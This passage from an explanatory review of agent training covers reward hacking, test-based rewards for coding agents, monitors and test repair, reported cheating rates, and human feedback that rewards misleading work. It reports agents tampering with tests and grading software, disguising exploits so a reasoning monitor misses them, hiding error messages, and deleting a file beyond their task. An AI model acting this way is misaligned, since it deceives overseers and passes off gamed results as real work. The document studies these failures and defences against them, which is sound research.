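Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WebAgent-R1*, trained two small language models to carry out tasks on copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a code repository. The models first copied 9,460 demonstrations. They then practised on 647 tasks, with a reward of 1 if a rule-based check found the right result and 0 otherwise. A separate set of 165 tasks measured success:

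| Model | Untrained | After cloning | After cloning and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| 8 billion parameters | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |

The larger model gained barely more than the smaller one from cloning, but far more from practice. With the smaller model, practice raised success on the code repository from 16.7% to 53.3%, while success on the forum fell from 42.1% to 26.3%. The forum had only about 19 test tasks, so that drop amounts to three tasks. Wei and colleagues describe the cloning stage as crucial, so these figures don't show what practice could achieve on its own.

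In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a small language model both ways, separately and in sequence. The model had to find out why an AI training run was failing and correct its settings, and a program gave partial credit for each correct part of the answer. On the harder test set, the untrained model scored 0.309. Training it to copy 1,200 correct answers raised the score to 0.828, while reinforcement learning from the program's scores alone raised it to 0.325. Reinforcement learning after copying gave 0.830, an improvement over copying alone that was too small to distinguish from chance.

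The setup of this comparison strongly favours copying. The program that generated the problems also supplied the answers, so every demonstration was perfect and free. The practice was short, at 60 training steps or about 7,700 attempts, and computing for the whole study cost $8.69. The result shows that copying good answers is a much faster way to start, but it gives little evidence of how well agents would do after long practice.

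Leading computer-use agents get far more practice. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an Alibaba agent that trains on about 40,000 tasks with programmed checks, running in tens of thousands of simulated computers at once. In the last round of training, practice raised the score on held-out tasks from 0.734 to 0.770. The team used those same tasks to pick the best of many checkpoints, so the true gain is probably a little smaller. Alibaba still pays people to record themselves using design programs such as Blender, because an agent is unlikely to discover how to use them from only a pass or fail at the end of a task.

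### When practice has something to learn from

A common training algorithm for language-model agents explains much of this pattern. It makes several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative. If all the attempts get the same reward, every $r_i - \bar r$ is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

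With pass-or-fail rewards and groups of eight, the share of groups that contain both passes and fails depends on how often the agent succeeds:

| Agent's success rate | Groups with mixed results |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 8% |

Practice therefore teaches the most when an agent succeeds some of the time. An agent that never succeeds first needs demonstrations or a denser reward, as in the search for a chair. In Kingetsu and colleagues' tests on altered tasks, average success after practice was only 26.0% where the agent had started at zero, compared with 91.7% where it had started with at least one success in 50 attempts. The tasks that started at zero were probably also harder, which would account for some of the difference. On the tasks with moved objects, the agent did nearly as well after practice where it had started with few successes as where it had started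 with many.

Partial credit doesn't always help, because an agent can earn the same partial score every time. After copying, Sagtani and Garg's model got identical scores on all three test attempts for 95 of the 160 hard tasks it hadn't mastered. It kept making the same mistake, which they suspect is why practice added so little.

According to *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), copying works worse when the successful examples are diverse and follow no common strategy. A reward for success is the same for all of these solutions, so the agent can settle on whichever one it performs best.

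Reinforcement learning can also improve performance on common cases while worsening it on rare ones. In *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations* (2026), reinforcement learning alone raised a simulated robot's success at grasping ordinary test objects by about 20 points. Its success fell by about 10 points on 71 hard cases that it had not practised, though the way the team selected those cases exaggerates the drop. When the robot also trained on grasps that people had demonstrated in virtual reality for other hard cases, it made the same gain on ordinary objects without getting worse on the 71 hard cases.

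## Why do agents exploit written rewards?

If a written reward gives a high score to behavior the programmer didn't want, an agent that happens to try that behavior will do it more often, even without any intention to cheat.

### The boat that never finished

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress towards the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned from this score. It found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets every time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

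OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that a high score meant good racing. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping that isn't potential-based, which lets the boat circle back and hit the targets again without losing reward. OpenAI suggested using human demonstrations, since almost anyone would try to complete the course. It also thought that even a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

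### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares the true reward, which measures what people want, with a proxy, the reward that the agent trains on. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

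$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the score and makes the behaviour worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the code rewards only the attic:

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
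| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the code rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen. Among robots that always clean the same rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because a clean kitchen is never worth more than one of the rewarded rooms. But policies can also act at random. One robot cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans the other rooms, so its proxy return is 0.6. Another cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen every time. Its proxy return is only 0.5, but the owner gets 1.5 clean rooms on average instead of 0.6.

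The same trick works for almost any proxy. If the proxy gives two policies the same score but the owner prefers one, a small random change to the worse policy can give it the higher proxy score. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. A proxy of the first kind is as hard to write as the true reward, and the agent learns nothing from a constant score. The result still holds if the agent only considers policies that are close to the best under the proxy, but not if it chooses from a finite list of policies, where there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

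The definition is so strict that it counts a pair as hackable even if training would never find the policy with the low score and the good behaviour. For example, Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition of reward hacking that is closer to everyday use. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and say that a policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. The CoastRunners boat meets this definition if the base policy is an ordinary player who finishes the race. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this looser definition to prove that the best policy under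 its repaired reward does at least as well as the base policy, which is a much weaker guarantee than unhackability.

### Stronger agents and flawed rewards

A flaw in a written reward does no harm until an agent finds it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents find more flaws. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each reward. In five of the nine cases, larger networks got a lower true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden.

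In one traffic simulation, the goal was to shorten the average journey time, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks steered a car from the ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars average 25 metres per second when one of them merges. If that car stops instead and the other 19 drive at 28, the average speed rises to 26.6, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

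The type of flaw seemed to matter, though nine cases are too few to be sure:

| Flaw in the reward | Example | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right measures, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 cases |
| Wrong measure of the goal | Speed instead of journey time | 3 of 4 cases |
| Right measure, too few places | Speed only near the ramp | 1 of 1 case |

In most cases the flawed reward and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a designer who compared them on ordinary behaviour might not have noticed a problem. Longer training could also do harm. With one flawed *Riverraid* reward, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

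Greater capability doesn't always lead to exploitation. Another *Riverraid* reward function favored surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more of both rewards, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane from moving.

### Turning a code change into a reward

For agents that write software, the usual written reward is a set of tests. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, describes how Alibaba's developers produce such rewards in bulk from public software projects:

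1. They take a change that fixed a reported problem and that the project has already merged. They separate the fix from the tests that came with it.
2. They restore the project to its state before the change.
3. They add the tests and run them. The tests have to fail, because the problem is still there.
4. They add the fix and run the tests again. This time they have to pass.
5. The agent gets the unfixed project and a description of the problem. It earns a reward only if the tests pass on its own code.

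If the tests don't fail on the broken version and pass on the working one, another agent tries to repair the test script. The method takes little work because the project's programmers have already written the tests. But steps 3 and 4 only show that the tests can distinguish one broken version from one working version, while an agent in training may submit thousands of others.

Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. If the tests only check that the program keeps running, a wrong solution that replaces the date with 1 March can pass. The tests can also reject a correct solution because they require an error message whose wording wasn't in the description. The Qwen Team even found tests that required a typo in the output. Training on these incorrect results teaches the agent bad solutions and discourages good ones.

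An agent can also take a deliberate shortcut, such as finding the published fix or altering the tests. Its code may then be correct, but the agent has had no practice fixing the problem. A developer can't tell this from the final code alone and has to check what the agent did along the way.

Mismatches between tests and instructions are common. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) cites a human review of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks taken from real projects. The reviewers marked 38.3% of the sampled tasks as poorly specified and 61.1% as having tests that might reject valid solutions.

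A carefully written verifier can do much better. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on tasks in phone apps such as email and calendars, compared its verifier with human labels on 450 trajectories. Of the attempts the verifier passed, 99% were successful, and it passed 95% of all successful attempts. It checks details such as account numbers with code and uses a language model for free text. When a language model judged on its own, only 53% of the attempts it passed were successful. These trajectories did not come from agents trained against the verifier, so the figures don't show how well it would withstand such training.

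### Removing bad tasks and watching for shortcuts

The Qwen Team used a filter to deal with faulty tests. A language-model agent explores each project, runs commands and reads the tests, then judges whether the description is clear enough and whether the tests match it. Measured against human labels, its F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) were 91 to 95 out of 100 for clarity and 75 to 81 for the match. To spot a mismatch, the agent has to work out which behaviour the tests cover.

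Tasks that an earlier model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it solved often. Developers who pick unsolved tasks because they look challenging may therefore collect broken ones. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three SWE-bench variants and made little difference on the third.

The filter doesn't stop an agent from taking shortcuts on a good task. The Qwen Team first removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the network where a task didn't need it. An automated review then looked for suspicious behaviour in the agent's attempts at the training tasks:

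| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing code with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving material that contains the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
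| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Most of these attempts passed less often than average, which the team takes as a sign that its precautions worked. Another explanation is that the agent used shortcuts mainly on tasks it found hard. Retrieving the solution was clearly associated with success. This is hard to prevent in advance because it depends on where the agent looks.

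The team therefore added a monitor. It records every command, network access and edited file, compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, and reduces the reward for attempts that match. At intervals, another agent reviews recent attempts and adds new shortcuts to the list. Averaged over the three SWE-bench variants, the results were:

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
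| Passed, not flagged ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, but flagged ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total fell by almost eight points, so a developer looking only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse. Without the monitor, clean solutions fell sharply late in training, though many attempts still passed.

These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the monitor used in training was also used to classify solutions as clean. An agent that learned to take shortcuts the monitor doesn't detect would score just as well. Conversely, some of the flagged solutions may have been legitimate. Having people check a sample of the clean solutions would show how often the monitor missed shortcuts.

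### Repairing the tests during training

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, a team at Tencent, argue against such penalties. A penalty leaves the faulty test in place, so an agent that hides its exploit still gets the full reward. If the detector makes a mistake in the other direction, the agent loses its reward for a valid solution. They propose leaving the reward alone and repairing the test instead:

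1. The agent attempts a task and receives whatever reward the current tests give.
2. Software examines the attempts that passed. It looks for changes to protected files and reads of data the agent shouldn't use, and runs the code again in a clean copy of the project.
3. If it finds something suspicious, a language model writes a repair for the tests or their surroundings.
4. The repair takes effect only if the task stays the same, the exploit now fails and known good solutions still pass.
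5. The software applies successful repairs to similar projects.

A false alarm does little harm under this system. If the suspicious solution was valid, a repair that blocks it should also block other good solutions, so step 4 rejects the repair. This happened with all 448 false alarms in the experiments.

Lu and colleagues planted eight types of flaw in 256 programming tasks and trained the same small model with different defences. The middle column shows the average share of attempts that exploited a flaw during training. The last column shows how many of 120 other tasks the model really solved at least once in eight attempts:

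| Defence | Hacking in training | Other tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalty, judged from reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalty, judged from code alone | 0.25% | 39.2% |
| Penalty, judged from running the code | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Removing tasks with flagged attempts | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Ignoring flagged attempts | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repairing the tests | 0.06% | 46.7% |

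The penalty based on the agent's reasoning failed because the agent learned to describe its exploits as ordinary engineering. The share of passing attempts in which the code matched the reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%, and the monitor eventually caught fewer than 1% of the exploits. When given only the code, the monitor caught the exploits but also penalised about 86 valid solutions for each exploit.

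Removing tasks failed for another reason. The formula in the previous section rewards an attempt for beating the average of its group. If only one attempt in a group of 16 passes and it is an exploit, it gets an advantage of 3.9. If 12 of the 16 pass, the exploit gets 0.6, the same as the honest solutions. Exploits therefore spread fastest on hard tasks, where few other attempts pass. In the run without a defence, hacking emerged 2.4 times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones. False alarms also triggered the removal rule, which had discarded 251 of the 256 tasks by step 55.

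The results only partly support the argument against penalties. Penalties based on the code, or on running it, also nearly eliminated hacking. The main advantage of repair was that the model solved more tasks. It solved eight more of the 120 tasks with repair than when flagged attempts were ignored. Each defence appears to have been tested in a single training run. The Qwen Team's monitor looks at commands and files, so the failure of penalties based on reasoning is weak evidence about how well it works.

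Repair was also easier in this experiment than it would be in real training. The researchers had designed the flaws themselves, the model had only 4 billion parameters, and they had first trained it on 3,000 examples of hacking so that exploits would appear quickly.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

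| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models Gray Swan tested cheated the least. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pan and colleagues, because a capable model can be better at finding exploits and still use them less often. Pan and colleagues trained their agents directly on a flawed reward, while Gray Swan tested finished models whose developers may have trained them not to cheat.

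Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than the formal one. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this definition includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

A model that rarely cheats in one test won't necessarily cheat rarely in another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games so that software could detect with certainty when a model used one. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden file containing the answer, but it exploited bugs in the game's code in 28% of trials. Across five models, cheating generally became more common as the games got harder. Forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

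How often agents cheat also depends on their situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

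In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on five leading models in cybersecurity tests. All five broke the rules, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when asked afterwards, they called this wrong less than half the time. The institute used a language model to find the violations and describes its counts as lower bounds because that model may have missed some.

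### Can repairs keep up with agents?

Lu and colleagues' results suggest that developers can fix flaws faster than agents exploit them. Eleven task-specific repairs, copied to similar projects, secured all 256 tasks and took about half an hour of computing on one graphics processor. Repairs applied 50 training steps late still prevented widespread hacking, because without any defence hacking became common only after about 70 steps.

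Developers can also look for flaws before training starts. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own verifiers and fixed the flaws they found. In one task, a program that stored earlier answers appeared to run 194 times as fast as the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the inputs each time it measures speed. But this search can miss flaws that an agent discovers only as it improves. When Lu and colleagues repaired tasks one by one before training, they fixed only nine of the 256, and hacking was as common as with no defence. Copying early repairs to similar projects secured 192 tasks and kept hacking at 0.05%, slightly below the rate with continuous repair, though the model solved fewer of the other tasks.

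The Qwen Team says that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents become more capable, and that continued training on an imperfect reward inevitably leads to reward hacking. It cites Skalse and colleagues, but their theorem shows only that a better score can go with worse behaviour, not that training will produce that outcome. The claim is also too broad, because some tasks can be checked completely. For example, a program can verify that a sorted list is in order and contains the same items as the original, which leaves a stronger agent nothing to exploit as long as it can't tamper with the program.

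For ordinary software work, though, the evidence favours the Qwen Team's view. A program's quality depends partly on expectations that nobody has written down, so its tests will be incomplete. The two views still overlap, since developers who repair tests throughout training are also changing the reward. Neither view settles whether developers will keep noticing exploits as agents improve.

Lu and colleagues found this problem in 32 tasks with only two or three test cases each. The agent learned formulas that gave the right answers in those cases and wrong ones elsewhere. The usual checks found nothing because the agent hadn't touched any protected files. The researchers then ran the passing solutions on new inputs and looked for disagreements, which show that at least one solution is wrong when a task has only one right answer. This reduced hacking from 22.3% to 2.1%. But comparing solutions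 won't reveal a mistake they all make, and catching it requires another way to check them against the instructions.

When researchers notice an exploit late, fixing it may not stop the agent from exploiting other flaws. In one run, the researchers began repairing tests only after the agent had learned to hack. Hacking on the repaired tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but on tasks that still had flaws, the agent kept exploiting them in 85.7% of attempts.

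## When does human annotation mislead an agent?

Human annotation misleads an agent when people give high ratings to work that only looks good, because an agent trained on those ratings will produce more of it. Annotators would probably have caught the CoastRunners exploit, since anyone watching the boat go round in circles can tell that it isn't racing.

### What annotators can't see

In 2017, OpenAI used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the robot instead held its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp. A flat picture gives few clues to depth, so even careful annotators could have made this mistake. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

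Other quantities, such as how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm, are harder to show in a video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving automated judges the measurements they need, such as the robot's speed when the task is about speed. Human annotators could see the same measurements on their screens.

People who judge computer agents often see only part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent can run the installation normally or add an instruction that discards any error messages.

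Suppose a working installation is worth 6 points and a failed one −4. A failure with a discarded error message is worth −5, because the user doesn't find out about it. Not trying is worth 0. The installation works half the time, and the log then reports success either way. An empty log means that the agent either didn't try or hid a failure, and the person considers these equally likely. They therefore rate an empty log at $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2.5$, which is better than the −4 for a visible error. On average, the agent gets:

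| What the agent does | True value | Person's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −2.5 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. Hiding an error leads to a better rating unless the person is more than 80% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

Suspicious annotators cause a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, and the person is 90% sure that an empty log hides a failure. The best choice is not to try, which is worth 0, while trying openly is worth −3. But the person rates an empty log even lower, at −4.5, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that nearly always fails. Lang and colleagues found both behaviours in small simulations with the same probabilities.

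They call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Let $G$ be the true return of an attempt and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the return the person expects from what they saw. The person's two possible errors are

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

A policy shows deceptive inflation if its rating and its average $E^+$ are both higher than the best policy's. It shows overjustification if it lowers the average $E^-$ and reduces the true return to do so. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

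They prove that the top-rated policy, which training favours, must show at least one of these behaviours if it isn't truly the best and the truly best policy doesn't also get the top rating. The proof assumes that the same situation always looks the same to the person. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the result holds even with infinitely many.

One remedy is to build into the learning algorithm what the person could see and would have concluded from it. In four simulated cases, the standard method never found the best policy, while the adapted method found it in three, once by luck. It failed when the agent could hide errors, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have discarded errors, so no comparison can distinguish an agent that discards them from one that doesn't. The adapted method also requires knowing exactly what each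 person believes.

Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many cheap judgements based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on the full record. An annotator who reads the agent's commands would see the instruction that discards errors, although it may be one line among thousands.

### Do agents learn to sound right?

Even when all the evidence is available, an annotator may not have time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

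For the reading task, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on human judgements of arguments about such texts and the other on general human comparisons of chatbot answers. There weren't enough human judgements of programs, so the researchers wrote a reward that imitated them. In a pilot study, people had written only about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. It agreed with people's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.63).

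Then 35 freelancers judged the reading answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing whether the output came from before or after training. They had three minutes per answer, with the text at hand, or ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. The share of correct outputs barely changed with training, but people's judgements did:

| Reward in training | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
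|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People tried at least as hard when judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. But the trained models' wrong arguments contained fewer contradictions and more convincing evidence, some of it made up. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test that people wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training usually failed the first one. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

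The reading results have since come under serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the texts to about a tenth of their average length during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the text. When they ran this set-up themselves, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

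They then repeated the experiment with chatbot comparisons, gave both models the full text, and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full text accounted for most of the improvement. They tested only one of the three rewards and didn't repeat the study with people.

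In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short. They withheld the text from the reward model on purpose, because real annotators can't check a long document for every answer.

The human study still shows that people approved more wrong answers after training. But the models had almost no way to learn to be right, and they could raise their reward only by sounding right. The reading experiment is therefore better evidence about judges who lack the facts, as in Lang and colleagues' analysis, than about human feedback in general. The programming results are less affected, although the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. But the reward in that experiment was a program, so the experiment shows what happens when an agent trains on people's checking habits, not on a reward model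 learned from their labels.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in chatbots. After they were trained on feedback, more than 80% of their answers got the top rating, but the chatbots also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and technically true statements that mislead. The experiment measured misleading language but didn't test whether it fooled anyone.

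### When a higher score means worse work

A reward model can mislead an agent even if every human judgement is right, because it imitates those judgements imperfectly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model whose scores counted as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from these comparisons, and a language model was then trained on the smaller models' scores.

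As training went on, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if the trained policy $\pi$ gives every answer the same probability as the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$, and it grows as the two diverge. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7. It falls back to zero when $d$ reaches 7.4, at which point the agent is no better than before training.

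The reward model must make systematic errors, such as overrating a kind of answer that was rare in its training data, because random errors alone can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality plus random noise, and both vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better, and noise accounts for the other point. Training would improve the answers by half as much as the scores rise, but it would never make them worse.

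With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Above that, more comparisons led to better answers and less over-optimisation. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the initial policy did no more than stopping training early. Larger language models didn't over-optimise more than smaller ones, but they compared only two sizes. When Pan and colleagues trained networks on flawed hand-written rewards, the larger networks did over-optimise more.

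*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn directly from comparisons without a separate reward model, and fitted the same curve to it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends using several reward models together, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.

Higher accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be better for training an agent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before they score an answer. These models beat simpler ones on test data, but their advantage often shrank or reversed once a policy was trained on their scores.

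Gao and colleagues' experiment defined the gold model's scores as the truth, so it leaves out errors that people make. It also used single answers to prompts, so the curve doesn't show how soon the peak would come for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

### The robot that opened the wrong drawer

A robot can learn to exploit a reward model even while it gets better at its task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that estimates from eight video frames whether a robot has followed its instruction. For comparison, they repeated the training with the simulator's own success check:

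| Reward | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's success check | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would have seen an improvement. Robometer also passed the usual accuracy test, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures made little progress on any drawer and were easy to recognise. Robometer scored successes above attempts that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time.

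To explain why both outcomes became more common, Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training with a penalty for leaving the initial policy. At the optimum, the new probability of an attempt $x$ is

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_{\text{init}}(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r(x)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose opening either drawer scores 0.6, every other attempt scores 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.4. Both drawers' attempts then become 2.7 times as likely relative to the rest. Success rises from 17% to 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to 25%, even though a wrong drawer never scores higher than the right one. It only has to score higher than the failures it replaces.

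Researchers can therefore spot the problem before training by scoring the initial policy's attempts. In a second task, the robot had to stack one cube and ignore another. Luo and colleagues correctly predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. In that arrangement, the robot stacked the wrong cube in 20% of attempts before training and 69% afterwards.

The trained policies behaved similarly on a physical robot arm. After training with Robometer, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 24% of 120 trials, compared with 8% before training and 10% after training on the success check.

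The repair needs no new labels. The software redraws each video with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, and Robometer scores the new version. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward. With this reward function, success rose by 14.1 points, while openings of the wrong drawer rose by only 1.9 points. The method is easy in a simulator, where software can redraw any scene, but harder with real video.

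Robometer didn't learn anything during these experiments. A person comparing clips from the robot's latest attempts could easily see that it had opened the wrong drawer, so new human labels might have corrected this error too.

### Labels go out of date

Annotators can only judge behaviour that the agent has already produced. Abramson and colleagues note that a reward model is useful only near the policy whose behaviour people labelled, so people have to keep labelling as the agent changes. If they stop, the agent can end up like the *Pong* agent that learned to return balls but not to score. Cloned policies have a similar problem when their errors compound.

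The obvious solution is to annotate the new agent's episodes and train again. Abramson and colleagues tested this on one task, building towers in Playhouse. They collected and annotated 55,000 episodes from the cloned agent, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train a new agent. They then added 66,000 annotated episodes from the new agent to the data and repeated the training. The agent improved in both rounds and ended up scoring higher than human players.

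Retraining the reward model on new feedback may help less with each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation usually decreased over the rounds, but the policy also improved less each time. Policies that had over-optimised early often failed to recover later. Starting each round from the original policy avoided this, but limited how far the policy could improve.

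Developers can also prepare a reward model for failures the agent hasn't made yet. For about a third of the episodes, Abramson and colleagues created artificial failures by replacing the instruction or the agent's answer with one from another episode. Similarly, a recording of a robot opening the upper drawer could serve as a failed attempt to open the middle one.

### Short-sighted judgements

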